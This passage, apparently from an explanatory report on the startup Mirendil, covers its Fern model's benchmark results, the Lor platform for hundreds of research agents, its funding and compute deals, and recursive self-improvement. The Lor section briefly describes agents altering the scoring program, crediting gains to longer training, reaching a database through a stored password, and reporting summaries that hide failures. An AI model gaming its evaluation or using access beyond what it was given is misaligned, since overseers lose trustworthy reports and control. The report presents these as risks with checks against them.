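Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) wrote *RULER* in response to the popular "needle in a haystack" test, in which researchers hide one fact in a long text and ask the model for it. They tested 17 models with advertised context windows of at least 32,000 tokens. Almost all had nearly perfect scores on the simple needle test but got much worse on harder tasks as the text grew, and only about half still performed acceptably at 32,000 tokens.

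The test has 13 tasks in four groups:

- **Retrieval.** The text says that the magic number for "long-context" is 12345, and the model has to find it. Harder versions add similar facts as decoys, or require several answers.
- **Tracing.** The text says `X1 = 12345` in one place, `X2 = X1` much later, and `X3 = X2` later still. The model has to name every variable equal to 12345.
- **Aggregation.** The model has to find the most common words in a long list.
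- **Question answering.** The model has to answer a question using a few relevant paragraphs hidden among many irrelevant ones.

Mirendil ran 20 examples of each task it reported at ten million tokens. The intervals below are the range of true success rates that would fit each result reasonably well:

| Task | Fern's score | Correct answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a single item | 100% | 20 of 20 | 84% to 100% |
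| Finding one item among similar ones | 90% | 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% |
| Questions that take several steps | 45% | 9 of 20 | 26% to 66% |

Hsieh and colleagues used 500 examples for each task and length, enough to give a score of 45% an interval of only about 41% to 49%. But 500 examples at Fern's full length would mean reading five billion tokens per task, so Mirendil understandably ran fewer.

The retrieval results show that Fern can find a particular fact in a huge amount of text, at least when the question specifies what to look for.

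A question with several steps is harder because the model must find the first answer before it can look for the next. To diagnose the failed run, Fern would have to trace the jump in the loss to one machine, that machine to its restart, and the restart to the old file, even though the original question doesn't mention a restart.

Small retrieval errors add up over several steps, but they may not explain all of the drop. If Fern found each item 90% of the time and a question needed two items, it should answer about 81% of questions correctly, or 16 out of 20. It answered nine correctly. However, its true retrieval rate could be as low as 70%, which would give 49% over two steps, close to the actual result. Twenty examples are too few to tell whether Fern has trouble finding the facts or combining them.

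It would also help to ask Fern the same questions with only 4,000 tokens of surrounding text. If it still got only half of them right, the problem would be its reasoning in general, not the long window.

None of the three results covers aggregation, which someone auditing a dataset would need most. Estimating how much of a sample is junk requires attention to all of it, rather than finding a single line. 杨 reports that Mirendil described RULER as a basic check and promised fuller long-context results later.

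Magic's *100M Token Context Windows* proposes a stricter test of multi-step reasoning called HashHop. It fills the text with pairs of random strings that link into chains, and the model may have to go directly from the first string to the sixth. Because the strings are random, the model can't guess the answer or spot the important sentence by its looking out of place. HashHop would probably be difficult for Fern, judging by its 45%.

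### Fern's scores on software tasks

Mirendil also tested Fern on four sets of programming tasks. The best available comparisons come from different sources, which may have run the models with different software, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Test | Type of task | Fern | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real problems in Python projects | 73.4% | Claude Fable 5: 93.9%; Qwen3.5-35B: 70.0%; Ornith-1.0-9B: 69.4% |
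| SWE Atlas QnA | Answering questions about a codebase | 53.2% | Ornith-1.0-9B: 17.9%; Qwen3.5-35B: 13.2% |
| DeepSWE | Long engineering tasks | 44.2% | Claude Sonnet 5.5: 71.0%; GPT-6 Luna: 66.6%; Claude Haiku 5.5: 59.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 6.1% | No comparable score |

The Fable 5 score comes from CodingFleet's *SWE bench*, the Qwen and Ornith scores from a model description on AlphaNeural, and the DeepSWE comparisons from Subquadratic.

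SWE-bench Verified used to be the standard test of AI programming, but it is no longer very informative. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, OpenAI said in February 2026 that models had seen some of the problems in training, and that many of the automatic tests it checked rejected correct solutions. A model's score can therefore be inflated by memorization or lowered by faulty tests.

SWE-bench Verified hardly separates Fern from Ornith, a model with about 9 billion parameters, at most a tenth of Fern's size. Fern scores only four points higher than Ornith on that benchmark but three times as high on questions about codebases, so the two models are clearly not equally good at understanding software.

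The 53.2% is probably Fern's most encouraging software score, because understanding a large codebase is close to what Mirendil wants the model for. That ability matters more to a researcher with a 500,000-line repository than another fix to a well-known Python project. But both comparison models are small, so the score does not show that Fern is close to the best models.

DeepSWE gives a better idea of where Fern stands among current commercial models. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) describes 113 long tasks, graded by running the agent's submitted code on a clean system. If Mirendil used this version, Fern solved about 50 of them. It trails Haiku 5.5, part of Anthropic's cheap, fast line of models, by almost 16 points. Mirendil also presents Fern as an efficient model for large volumes of work, so Haiku is a fairer comparison than the much more expensive Fable.

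Fern fails about 15 of every 16 Terminal-Bench tasks, which is a poor score in absolute terms. How it compares with other models is less clear. Ornith scored 43.1% on version 2.1, but scores on different versions are not comparable, and newer versions of a benchmark are usually harder.

Fern has had only a short round of post-training, the stage where models learn most of what these tests measure, so later versions could improve quickly. For now, a researcher with a normal-sized programming task would be better off with an established model. The argument for using Fern depends on tasks where the main difficulty is the amount of material, which the four software tests don't measure.

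### Other models with very long windows

Fern's window is much longer than those of the best-known models, but it is not the longest or the first of its size.

| Model | Context window | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Magic's LTM-2-mini | 100 million tokens | August 2024 |
| Refiant's Protea | 10 million | July 2026 |
| Mirendil's Fern 0.1 | 10 million | October 2026 |
| Subquadratic's SubQ Savant | 4 million | December 2026 |

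SiliconANGLE's *Refiant goes where rivals only promised with a 10 million-token AI model* (2026) reports that most leading models perform worse after a few hundred thousand tokens, whatever their official limit. So a model that works well throughout a shorter window can be more useful than one with a higher official limit.

Savant is the closest competitor with detailed results. Subquadratic reports that it averages 92.6% across all 13 RULER tasks at four million tokens. Fern's three scores average 78%, but they cover fewer tasks and a text two and a half times as long, so we can't tell from these averages which model is better. Running Fern on all 13 tasks at four million tokens would allow a direct comparison. Savant also scored 66.4% on DeepSWE, far ahead of Fern and level with GPT-6 Luna, which suggests that a model can have a very long context window without losing ordinary programming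 ability.

The large companies have concentrated on making shorter windows cheaper. In March 2026 Anthropic began charging its standard price for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 across their full one-million-token windows, Willison noted. At that time Google charged extra for Gemini 3.1 Pro above 200,000 tokens, and OpenAI did the same for GPT-5.4 above 272,000. Mirendil has not yet published a price for Fern.

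Developers can apply for early access to Fern, but it still had no general release date in mid-November, according to EconoTimes. Savant went on sale on 2 December.

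## Lor, a platform for running hundreds of research agents

Lor is the first Mirendil product that outsiders can use, though only by invitation. 智东西 reports that it entered private testing on 28 October 2026, two days after the Fern announcement. A user gives Lor a project, and the platform can run hundreds of agents that write code and conduct experiments for days or weeks. Mirendil says Lor is meant to give everyone else the way of working that produced Mirendil-Base, and that the company uses it every day for its own research. The press has not named any other users.

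The agents can run on Fern or on other developers' models, including Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok, Kimi and DeepSeek, so a user can give each job to the model that does it best. The other developers' terms presumably still apply inside Lor, including Anthropic's ban on competing products.

Lor keeps the agents separate from the computers they work on. An agent decides which command to run, and Lor sends the command to a machine the user has chosen, so a laboratory could let agents start training runs on its own server without moving its data. Agents can also request extra machines, which they fully control, and release them afterwards.

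According to 智东西, agents work only on machines the user has added, and the user can remove a machine at any time. This limit is useful, but a machine often gives access to other systems. If the laboratory's server stores a password for a shared database, an agent working on that server could probably use the database too.

Mirendil has shown a few example runs. In one, 102 agents turned 100 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from PyTorch into "environments", taking eight minutes each on average. A single agent would have needed about 13 and a half hours to do all 100. The environments are probably practice tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model has to make the same change and pass the same tests. In another run, agents found a security hole in LiteLLM, a tool that connects programs to different AI models, and fixed it overnight.

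These are good demonstrations of agents doing a lot of software work at once. The PyTorch job was unusually easy to divide, though, because no agent had to wait for another's result. Research often can't be split up like this. 100 agents can finish 100 independent one-hour experiments in an hour, but if the experiments have to happen in ten rounds, each depending on the last, the project takes at least ten hours however many agents there are.

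### One research cycle

A research project on Lor would go roughly like this:

1. A person states a goal and a measure of success.
2. Agents propose experiments.
3. They write the code.
4. They run it on the available machines.
5. They read the results and choose the next experiments.
6. The person inspects the work, and stops agents or changes their direction.

The robotics team from earlier wants a warning when a machine starts to drift out of alignment. Suppose it has sensor recordings from 1,000 days, and the machine was drifting on 20 of them.

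A better measure than accuracy or the share of drifts caught would be the total cost of missed drifts and false alarms. A model that never gives a warning is 98% accurate, and one that gives a warning every day catches all the drifts. If a missed drift ruins $5,000 worth of parts and a false alarm costs $100 in lost time, never warning costs $100,000 and always warning costs $98,000, while a model that catches 16 drifts and gives 50 false alarms costs $25,000.

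Even this measure can improve without the warnings getting any better. For example, technicians may have switched on an extra sensor whenever they suspected a problem. A model could then "predict" drift by checking whether that sensor was on. It would score very well on the old recordings, but in the factory it would only warn people who already suspected a problem. An agent can't determine why the sensor was on unless somebody provides that information.

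The agents' proposals may also be too narrow. Ha (2026) writes in *The Agentic Scientist* that fully autonomous research agents have a "limited ideation radius" and search by "myopic hill-climbing". Hill-climbing means making a small change, keeping it if the score improves, and repeating. Suppose a larger network raises the robotics team's cost from $25,000 to $28,000 because it memorises the few drifts in the data. On the original network, a setting that discourages memorising raises the cost to $27,000 because that network is too small to need it. Both changes together might cut the cost to $18,000, but an agent that rejects each change on its own will never try the combination.

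Code can go wrong in ways that make a result look better than it is. An agent might train its new model for twice as long as the old one, then credit the improvement to its new idea. It might also change the program that calculates the score. The team can guard against this by keeping the scoring program and some of the recordings on a computer it hasn't added to Lor, and checking the final model there.

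Running the experiments is mostly routine, but an agent that fails to release its machines wastes money. If 100 agents each left an eight-chip machine idle for ten hours, the bill would be about $23,000 at the $2.90 per chip-hour that Vergnes paid.

The best score out of hundreds is partly luck, as with the 500 drug-target models described earlier, so the results need careful reading. An agent that mistakes a lucky score for progress will also base its next experiments on it.

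A person can catch many of these mistakes. MoveTheNeedle.news reports that a researcher using Lor can follow individual agents, stop them and examine their results before deciding what to pursue. But if 200 agents each finish one experiment an hour, they produce 1,600 results in an eight-hour day. Reading them all at two minutes each would take 53 hours. In practice the researcher will read summaries written by agents and inspect only a few experiments closely.

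### An illustration: predicting the strength of alloys

In this invented example, a materials group wants to predict the strength of an aluminium alloy from its composition and heat treatment. Over ten years it has measured 3,000 samples by pulling them until they broke. Nobody in the group has trained a neural network.

Lor's agents could do most of the computer work. They could read the group's spreadsheets, convert the units, point out missing entries, and compare several kinds of model. They could then tune the best one and write software that lets the group type in a recipe and get a prediction. If engineering is what holds this group back, as Mirendil's founders argue, Lor would help a lot.

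**Data quality.** Suppose the group replaced its testing machine in 2021 with one that reads 5% too high, and started making alloys with more magnesium around the same time. The model will overestimate how much strength magnesium adds. If nearly all the high-magnesium samples went through the new machine, more analysis can't fix this, because either the magnesium or the machine could explain the higher readings. Somebody has to find leftover pieces of the old alloys and break them on the new machine. An agent could suggest this, but only if it had a record of the replacement, which may not be in the spreadsheet.

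**A fair test set.** As with the drug-target compounds, near-copies of the test samples must stay out of the training data, so that the model is tested only on recipes that are new to it. The group can also check the agents' work without understanding neural networks, because it knows how much its own measurements vary. When it makes the same alloy several times, the measured strengths typically differ from their average by about 10 megapascals (MPa), so even a perfect model would miss a typical measurement by about that much. If the agents report a typical error of 4 MPa, something has gone wrong.

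**Laboratory checks.** The finished model might score 100,000 recipes, from which the agents pick the 20 with the highest predicted strength. Some will be strong, but the model will have overestimated others, so the 20 will probably be weaker on average than predicted. The group has to make and test them, and it should also test ten recipes chosen at random to see whether the 20 are any better than the rest. It also has to check properties other than strength, because a strong alloy could crack during casting or corrode in sea air.

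Training is cheap at this scale. If the agents do 500 ten-minute training runs on one chip, they use about 83 chip-hours, or $240 at Vergnes's rate. Running the agents may cost more. If each experiment uses 400,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $5, the 500 experiments cost $1,000. Making and testing 30 alloys at $200 each would cost $6,000, more than the training and the agents combined.

The number of tokens is the least certain part of this estimate. In the web browser experiment described earlier, the coding company Cursor's agents used "trillions of tokens", according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026) in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. That is on the order of a million tokens per line of code. If a materials group's agents used tokens at anything like this rate, they would be very expensive to run.

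Lor's free test period may not cover rented chips or other developers' models. As MoveTheNeedle.news points out, a small team will need to know how much computing its project requires and what Lor will cost after the test period.

### Other systems for automated experiments

Several other groups have built systems like Lor. They differ mainly in who checks the work.

Cursor's system used agents for this too. "Planner" agents divided the project into tasks, "worker" agents carried them out, and a "judge" agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was finished. The system can run all night without a person, but it depends on the judge being right.

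The Agentic Scientist, the system that Ha describes, has more checks. It divides a research project into eight stages:

1. Draft the task.
2. Generate ideas.
3. Plan the work.
4. Run experiments in a closed-off environment.
5. Collect the results.
6. Build baselines and ablations.
7. Analyse the findings.
8. Write a report.

A baseline is an existing method to compare the new one with. An ablation removes one part of the new method to see whether that part was helping. Making these comparisons a separate stage is a sensible way to catch unfair tests, such as when an agent trains its own model for twice as long as the baseline. A controlling program manages the agents, which work in parallel, and checks each stage against a list of requirements.

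People can work alongside the system or leave it to run alone. Ha's team used an early version as an assistant on one research paper, which the artificial life conference ALIFE accepted for 2026. The system can therefore contribute to publishable research, but one paper written with human help is little evidence of what it could do alone. Ha also ran it without people on open-ended machine learning problems, and reports that it could make discoveries in different areas of computational research.

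The most relevant result for Mirendil comes from Ha's ablations of the system, which suggest that reliable autonomous research depends on how the agents are coordinated as well as on the underlying models. If so, Lor could be worth paying for even though its customers can already get Claude or GPT elsewhere. But it would have to coordinate agents better than its competitors do, and Mirendil hasn't published a comparison.

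Automated checking has its own problems. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) compares automated research systems with each other and with human work. It concludes that the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system that reviews papers, "cannot be trusted in isolation". Reviews that also examined the artifacts behind a paper, such as its code, revealed three kinds of failure. This gives Lor users a good reason to read the code behind an important result instead of relying on the agents' report. The paper also concludes that computing power is not the bottleneck, so adding more agents may not improve the quality of the research much.

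#### When experiments are slow

Most tests of research agents use experiments that finish quickly on a computer. *SlowLab* (Feng, 2026) tested agents on slow ones. Each agent ran a simulated four-compartment greenhouse for a year. It decided when to start crops under different climate settings, whether to stop a crop early, and which measurements to read. At the end it recommended one climate setting, which a separate program scored in weather the agent hadn't seen.

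Feng registered the study's plan in advance, then ran three cheap language models on 48 sites. The models' recommendations were about as good as a standard grower's setting, so a year of experiments had brought very little improvement. They did clearly worse than **Bayesian optimisation**, a much older statistical method that started from the same standard setting. That method uses the results so far to estimate how good each untried setting would be and how uncertain the estimate is, then tries one that looks good or could turn out much better than expected.

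The agents planted all four compartments at the same time, waited, and then planted them all again, so nothing they measured during a season could change what they planted. Staggering the crops could have let early results from one compartment guide the next, but that alone might not have helped much, because reading measurements during the season didn't improve any method's result. Feng also let other methods reanalyse the collected evidence, and their recommendations weren't significantly better. The main problem seems to have been where the agents started and which experiments they chose, rather than how they interpreted the data.

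This matters for the alloy group because casting and testing metal is also slow. Stronger models might outperform the three cheap ones in the study, and results from a simulated greenhouse may not apply to a foundry. But as an easy precaution, the group can ask Lor's agents to run Bayesian optimisation as well, which takes very little code, and compare its suggestions with the agents' own before melting any metal.

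### What a person directing the agents can correct

A platform like Lor also has the weaknesses of the models it runs. Lor lets users choose between models, which helps a little because they can try several on a small part of a project before choosing one for the rest. The person directing the agents has to correct the remaining weaknesses, and some are much easier to correct than others.

An agent that settles for its first attempt is probably the easiest to deal with. A user can tell ten agents to solve the same problem separately, then compare their solutions on data that none of the agents has seen. This works best with models from different developers, because ten copies of one model may all start with the same idea. It costs more than running one agent, but it needs little expertise.

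A person can also supply new ideas, which would help with the narrow range that Ha describes. In the Mirendil-Base project, an AI researcher chose which ideas to pursue. The alloy group could do part of that job. For example, it might know that slow cooling weakens a certain kind of alloy, and tell the agents to include the cooling rate. But the group would be much less likely to come up with a new way of training the model, so it would depend on the agents for that.

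Important findings that the agents overlook are probably the hardest mistakes to correct, because the person sees the project mainly through the agents' summaries. Suppose the alloy model works well overall but fails on every sample with more than 2% copper. If the agents report only the average error, the group won't know to ask about the failures. It could ask for the errors on each type of alloy or look at the 20 worst predictions itself, but an experienced researcher is much more likely to do this than a first-time user.

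The person should also make the final comparison, because an agent may be a poor judge of another agent's work. The alloy group may have a simple formula that a colleague worked out by hand, and an agent might replace it with a neural network that is worse. The group should test both on alloys that neither the colleague nor the network had seen, rather than ask an agent which is better.

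## The $1 billion funding round and the cost of computing, November 2026

On 22 September 2026, three months after Mirendil's launch, Bloomberg reported that the company was in funding talks at a much higher valuation of $5 billion, citing people familiar with the matter, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Alumni Startup Sees Valuation Jump Fivefold* (2026). Rojas adds that Mirendil was seeking up to $1 billion, with Kleiner Perkins leading the round.

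Mirendil announced on 12 November that it had raised the full $1 billion. Kleiner Perkins and the investment firm Clearlake Capital led the round. Google, Battery Ventures, Doerr Capital, Gil & Co, M13, Pear VC and S32 also took part. Andreessen Horowitz and Nvidia, both earlier investors, are not listed, but they may still have put in more money, since Mirendil mentions other "new and existing investors".

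The company gave no valuation and, according to EconoTimes, did not disclose individual investments or a detailed spending plan. MoveTheNeedle.news reports that The Wall Street Journal put the valuation at $5 billion, the same figure as in September. Investors were therefore discussing this price a month before Mirendil published anything about Mirendil-Base. The training project was roughly three-quarters finished by then, and investors may well have seen early results in private.

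### How the round changes who owns the company

If the $5 billion valuation is post-money, the new investors own 20% of Mirendil. If it is pre-money, the company was worth $6 billion after the round, and they own 16.7%. The percentages are the same as for the seed round because Mirendil raised a fifth of the stated valuation both times.

The seed investors' percentage shrinks in the second round, although they sell nothing. Suppose both valuations are post-money and Mirendil had 100 million shares after the seed round:

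1. The seed investors own 20 million shares, which cost them $10 each.
2. Before the new cash arrives, the company is worth $4 billion, or $40 a share.
3. Mirendil creates 25 million new shares and sells them at $40 each, raising $1 billion.
4. There are now 125 million shares. The seed investors' 20 million are 16% of the company, and are worth $800 million.

Their stake has fallen from 20% to 16%, but its value has quadrupled. It has not gone up fivefold, as the headline valuation has, because $1 billion of the $5 billion is the new investors' own cash. The other combinations give different answers:

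| Seed valuation of $1 billion | Series A valuation of $5 billion | Seed investors' stake now | Value of their $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-money | Post-money | 16.0% | $800 million |
| Pre-money | Pre-money | 13.9% | $833 million |
| Post-money | Pre-money | 16.7% | $1 billion |
| Pre-money | Post-money | 13.3% | $667 million |

This leaves out Nvidia's undisclosed investment and any shares set aside for staff, both of which would change the percentages a little.

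The gains are also only on paper, since shares in a private company are hard to sell. Venture investors usually get a **liquidation preference**, which lets them recover their original investment before the founders and staff receive anything if the company is sold at a low price. Suppose the Series A investors have this right and own 20%, and Mirendil sells for $2 billion, 60% below its $5 billion valuation. An ordinary 20% stake would bring them $400 million, but the preference would let them take back their full $1 billion. The new investors probably paid partly for this kind of protection, so the $5 billion valuation is weaker evidence of what the whole company is worth than it seems.

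### The computing agreements

On 6 August, before its Series A, Mirendil announced a multi-year computing agreement with Google Cloud worth over $100 million, a figure that Enterprise DNA (2026) credits to TechCrunch. Neyshabur said the agreement was worth roughly half of the seed round, according to Sina's *Mirendil与谷歌云签订超1亿美元合同，以扩展自改进AI* (2026).

The agreement covers both Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and Nvidia chips that Google rents out. Google vice president Mowry (2026) wrote in *Mirendil taps AI Hypercomputer TPUs and GPUs for pre- and post-training applications* that a cluster of TPU v5P chips was already running for Mirendil and that Nvidia systems would follow soon. The two companies designed the set-up together, including the storage and networking, and Mirendil manages both kinds of chip through one Google service.

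At the $2.90 per chip-hour that Vergnes paid for Nvidia chips, $100 million would buy about 34 million chip-hours, enough to run around 1,300 chips continuously for three years. The earlier estimate for Mirendil-Base was a cluster of about the same size, which the project needed for only three and a half months. The actual number of chips depends on the contract's length and Google's prices, neither of which is public.

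Mirendil mixed two kinds of chips partly to save money. Some jobs run more cheaply on one kind than the other, and Mehta told reporters that matching jobs to chips would cut costs for Mirendil and eventually for its customers. The mix also let Mirendil get computing power quickly, according to Mowry. Tarre (2026), in *Mirendil taps Google Cloud AI hypercomputer for research*, describes a market where demand for chips has outstripped supply in places and many AI companies try not to depend on a single type.

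The drawback is that a kernel written for an Nvidia chip won't run on a TPU, so Mirendil has to write and test its fastest code twice. However, kernels are probably the easiest part of the work to give to agents.

#### Baseten

Mirendil also uses Baseten, a company that trains and runs AI models for its customers. MoveTheNeedle.news reports that Baseten supports some of Mirendil's reinforcement learning.

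This kind of training uses two groups of chips. One runs many copies of the model, which attempt tasks, and each attempt is called a **rollout**. The other, the trainer, uses the rollouts' scores to adjust the parameters. Each copy then needs the new parameters, or it will keep producing rollouts with the old ones. For a model with 400 billion parameters at two bytes each, that means sending 800 GB to every copy after every update.

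Baseten sells a service for this. The customer runs its own trainer, while Baseten runs the copies of the model on chips around the world and sends them only the parameter changes, which it says takes a few seconds. If an update changed 5% of the parameters, Baseten would send about 40 GB instead of 800 GB, plus a record of where the changes go. Baseten lists Mirendil as a customer of its training platform but doesn't say which service Mirendil uses. This one would suit a company that already has its own training software.

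### Why a company that trained a model for $10 million needs $1 billion

Mirendil-Base cost less than $10 million in computing, so the Series A could pay for at least 100 projects like it. Mirendil presumably doesn't want to train 100 models of that size, but its costs are likely to grow in several other ways.

By the earlier estimate, the final training run for a model with ten times the active parameters of Mirendil-Base would cost $50 million. Training it on three times as much text would raise that to $150 million. If the experiments beforehand cost as much as the final run, as the estimate assumed for Mirendil-Base, the total would be $300 million.

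Reinforcement learning, a part of post-training, is cheap when the tasks are short. At $5 per million tokens, a million attempts of 10,000 tokens each would cost $50,000. But Mirendil wants agents that work for days, and a million attempts that each filled Fern's ten-million-token context window would cost $50 million.

If Mirendil ran 500 agents nonstop on its own research, and each used a million tokens and one rented chip every hour, they would cost about $35 million a year. This assumes $5 per million tokens and $2.90 an hour per chip.

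If 1,000 customers each ran 20 agents for 2,000 hours a year, the tokens alone would cost $200 million. Customers should eventually pay for this, but Mirendil may have to reserve chips before it knows how many customers it will have.

Here is what two years might cost on these invented figures, with 100 staff at the $850,000 that Anthropic advertised as its top salary for the Discovery team:

| Expense over two years | Cost |
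|---|---|
| One much larger model, with experiments | $300 million |
| Post-training on long tasks | $50 million |
| Mirendil's own agents | $70 million |
| Customers' agents | $400 million |
| Staff | $170 million |
| **Total** | **$990 million** |

The cost of the customers' agents is the least certain, and fees could cover all of it. Without that cost, the money would last more than three years. Either way, a company with these plans could easily spend $1 billion, even if agents do nearly all of its engineering.

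### Investors who are also suppliers

Some of that money will probably go back to the investors. Google owns shares in Mirendil and rents computing power to it. Nvidia also owns shares and makes some of the chips that Google rents out. People call it circular financing when a supplier invests in a customer that then buys from it.

A hypothetical chipmaker invests $100 million in a start-up, which spends $80 million of it on the chipmaker's chips. The chips cost $30 million to make, so the chipmaker can report $80 million in sales and a $50 million profit on them. But it has $50 million less cash than before, because it paid out $130 million and got $80 million back. In return, it has a stake in the start-up.

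The sale is real. The chips exist, the start-up uses them, and the stake could turn out to be worth billions. The chipmaker also knows the industry well, so it may be good at choosing which start-ups to back. But if the start-up fails, the chipmaker loses a customer and an investment at the same time. Outsiders, such as a bank deciding whether to lend money for a new data centre, might also see $80 million of demand for chips without realising that the chipmaker had supplied the cash.

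Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati's AI company, is a much bigger example. In September it was in talks to raise $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia, according to Dina's *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (2026). In April it had expanded its agreement with Google Cloud in a deal reportedly worth "single-digit billions" (eWeek's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab Lands Billion-Dollar Google Cloud Deal* (2026)).

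It is hard to tell how much of Mirendil's spending on Google's cloud is funded by Google's investment, because Google could have invested $10 million or $300 million. If it invested $10 million, Mirendil will pay Google far more than it received. Unlike in the invented example, Mirendil signed the cloud agreement three months before it announced Google's investment. At the time, it could pay from its $200 million seed round.

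#### The Bank of England's warning

Two weeks after the Series A, the Bank of England warned about how companies are paying for AI. Its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the UK financial system, gave its view in the *Financial Stability Report* (2026). The committee called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Faisal (2026) in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*.

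The warning was mainly about the largest cloud companies: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. The Bank put their total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. This figure adds their existing debts to promises that don't appear as debt in their accounts, such as leases, orders and guarantees. It is not a forecast of losses. For example, a cloud company might promise to pay the rent on a data centre if the start-up using it goes bankrupt. Such promises could cost a great deal if many start-ups fail in the same year.

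The Bank expected these companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Pension funds and insurers commonly hold such bonds, so trouble in AI could affect people who never chose to invest in it.

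These findings are not about Mirendil itself, whose $1.2 billion is about 0.03% of the $4 trillion. It raised the money by selling shares, so its investors would bear most of the loss if it failed. Mirendil is connected to the findings because cloud companies borrow to build data centres, expecting customers like it to keep paying. One start-up defaulting on a $100 million contract would hardly matter to Google. The risk is that many start-ups depend on the same few investors, so a fall in enthusiasm for AI would hit them all together.

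### How Mirendil compares with other young companies

Rojas counts Mirendil among the best-funded new AI laboratories, together with Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Recursive Superintelligence. The companies below are all similarly young, though they do different things:

| Company | Work | Money | Where the money came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirendil | Automating AI research | $1.2 billion raised; valued at a reported $5 billion | Venture firms, Google and Nvidia |
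| Thinking Machines Lab | Frontier AI models | In talks for $5 billion to $6 billion in September 2026 | About half from Nvidia |
| Periodic Labs | AI scientists with automated laboratories | $300 million raised in its first big round | Andreessen Horowitz led |
| Coefficient Bio | AI for biology | Sold for just over $400 million | Anthropic, in shares |

Private American companies don't have to publish their revenue, so they are hard to compare by sales. Mirendil has not disclosed any revenue, and its only available product is free.

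Coefficient Bio sold for over $40 million per person, which gives a rough idea of what a small team of AI experts is worth to a large company. Mirendil's seed valuation was in the same range, at about $50 million for each of its 20 people. A $5 billion valuation works out to $250 million per person, or $125 million if the team has doubled since June. A company that only wanted the team would be unlikely to pay that much, so the new investors must expect Mirendil to build a large business.

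### Whether the price makes sense

The case for the price starts with the market gap described earlier, that the big AI companies have little reason to sell their research platforms. Matt Bornstein of Andreessen Horowitz told The Wall Street Journal that "structurally, there has to be an independent company" to sell such platforms (The Next Web (2026)). Kleiner Perkins goes further, and expects the laboratory that automates AI research to build something that can keep improving itself "toward any goal you point it at". Investors who believe this can justify the price even if they think success is unlikely. A one-in-20 chance of a $100 billion company is worth $5 billion on average, before allowing for the years of waiting and the shares sold in later rounds.

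Kleiner Perkins had also watched the company from the inside for months before investing again, which is decent evidence that the private results looked good. But the firm already owned part of Mirendil, so a higher price made its first investment look better. Clearlake had not led the seed round, so its judgment is somewhat more independent.

Mirendil has also roughly kept to the schedule it set in June, having announced both a model and a product by mid-November.

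Rojas, however, points out that much of the public case for the money rests on a single pretraining result. In one respect, that result works against the valuation. If one researcher can train a competitive coding model for $10 million, other companies with a similar researcher can too, and Mirendil-Base can't be worth much more than it would cost to copy. The $5 billion valuation has to come from Lor, much better models, or know-how that rivals can't easily reproduce.

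Lor's competitors will include Baseten, one of Mirendil's suppliers. Baseten sells tools for training open models on a customer's own data, and its researchers can work alongside the customer's team. One customer, which wanted a model to review merger documents, says this kind of training raised its model's pass rate from 29.9% to 63.0%. Mirendil would have to show that its agents can do such work better or more cheaply than Baseten's researchers.

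The customers Mirendil talks about most may also be too small to support a $5 billion valuation. If investors valued it at ten times annual revenue, as they might a mature software company, Mirendil would need $500 million in revenue a year. Training and agents for the whole project in the earlier alloy example cost about $1,240. If Mirendil charged twice that, it would need to sell around 200,000 such projects a year.

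Large companies could pay far more. A carmaker that spends $100 million a year developing AI might pay Mirendil $5 million to make that work 10% more efficient, and 100 such customers would bring in the $500 million. The lone scientist and the small robotics team could still use Lor, but big industrial customers would probably have to cover most of Mirendil's costs.

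## Whether AI that does AI research speeds up progress, and the risks

Mirendil says its mission is to solve recursive self-improvement, in which each improved AI is better at developing the next. Better AI makes research easier, but each further improvement takes more work as the easy ones run out, so progress will keep speeding up only if the first effect is stronger.

### When the loop speeds up

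Economists use a simple formula for this. Let A be the quality of AI software, meaning how much a model can do with a given amount of compute, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it:

dA/dt = A^(1−b) × R^c

The left side is the speed at which A rises. The exponent c measures how much extra effort helps. If c is 1, doubling the effort doubles the progress. It is lower if researchers often duplicate each other's work. b measures how much harder improvements get as the software gets better. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, A^(−b) × R^c.

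When people do the research, R rises only as fast as companies can hire. If AI supplies all the effort, R rises in proportion to A, so A can take the place of R:

growth rate = A^(c−b)

This rises over time only if c is larger than b. The table shows one case on each side, assuming that the first doubling of quality takes 12 months:

| Doubling of A | c = 1, b = 0.5 | c = 0.5, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
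| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 17 months |
| Third | 6 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 34 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 48 months |
| **Total** | **2.8 years** | **11.2 years** |

In the first case the growth rate is A^0.5, so each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. If this continued, the software would become infinitely good after 41 months, which is impossible, so something the formula leaves out, such as a shortage of chips, would have to slow progress first. In the second case each doubling takes 41% longer than the last. The software still ends up 32 times as good, so a loop can be very useful even if it never accelerates.

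Researchers usually estimate the ratio c/b from past data on how many times software quality doubled each time total research effort doubled. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research group, used a central value of about 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both columns of the table. Even a ratio of 1.2 could mean only a gentle acceleration. With c = 0.6 and b = 0.5, for example, each doubling takes 93% as long as the last.

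The formula also assumes that AI does all the research, but with Mirendil-Base, one person decided what to try and which results to believe. If the agents spent half their time waiting for that person, making them twice as good would not have doubled R.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

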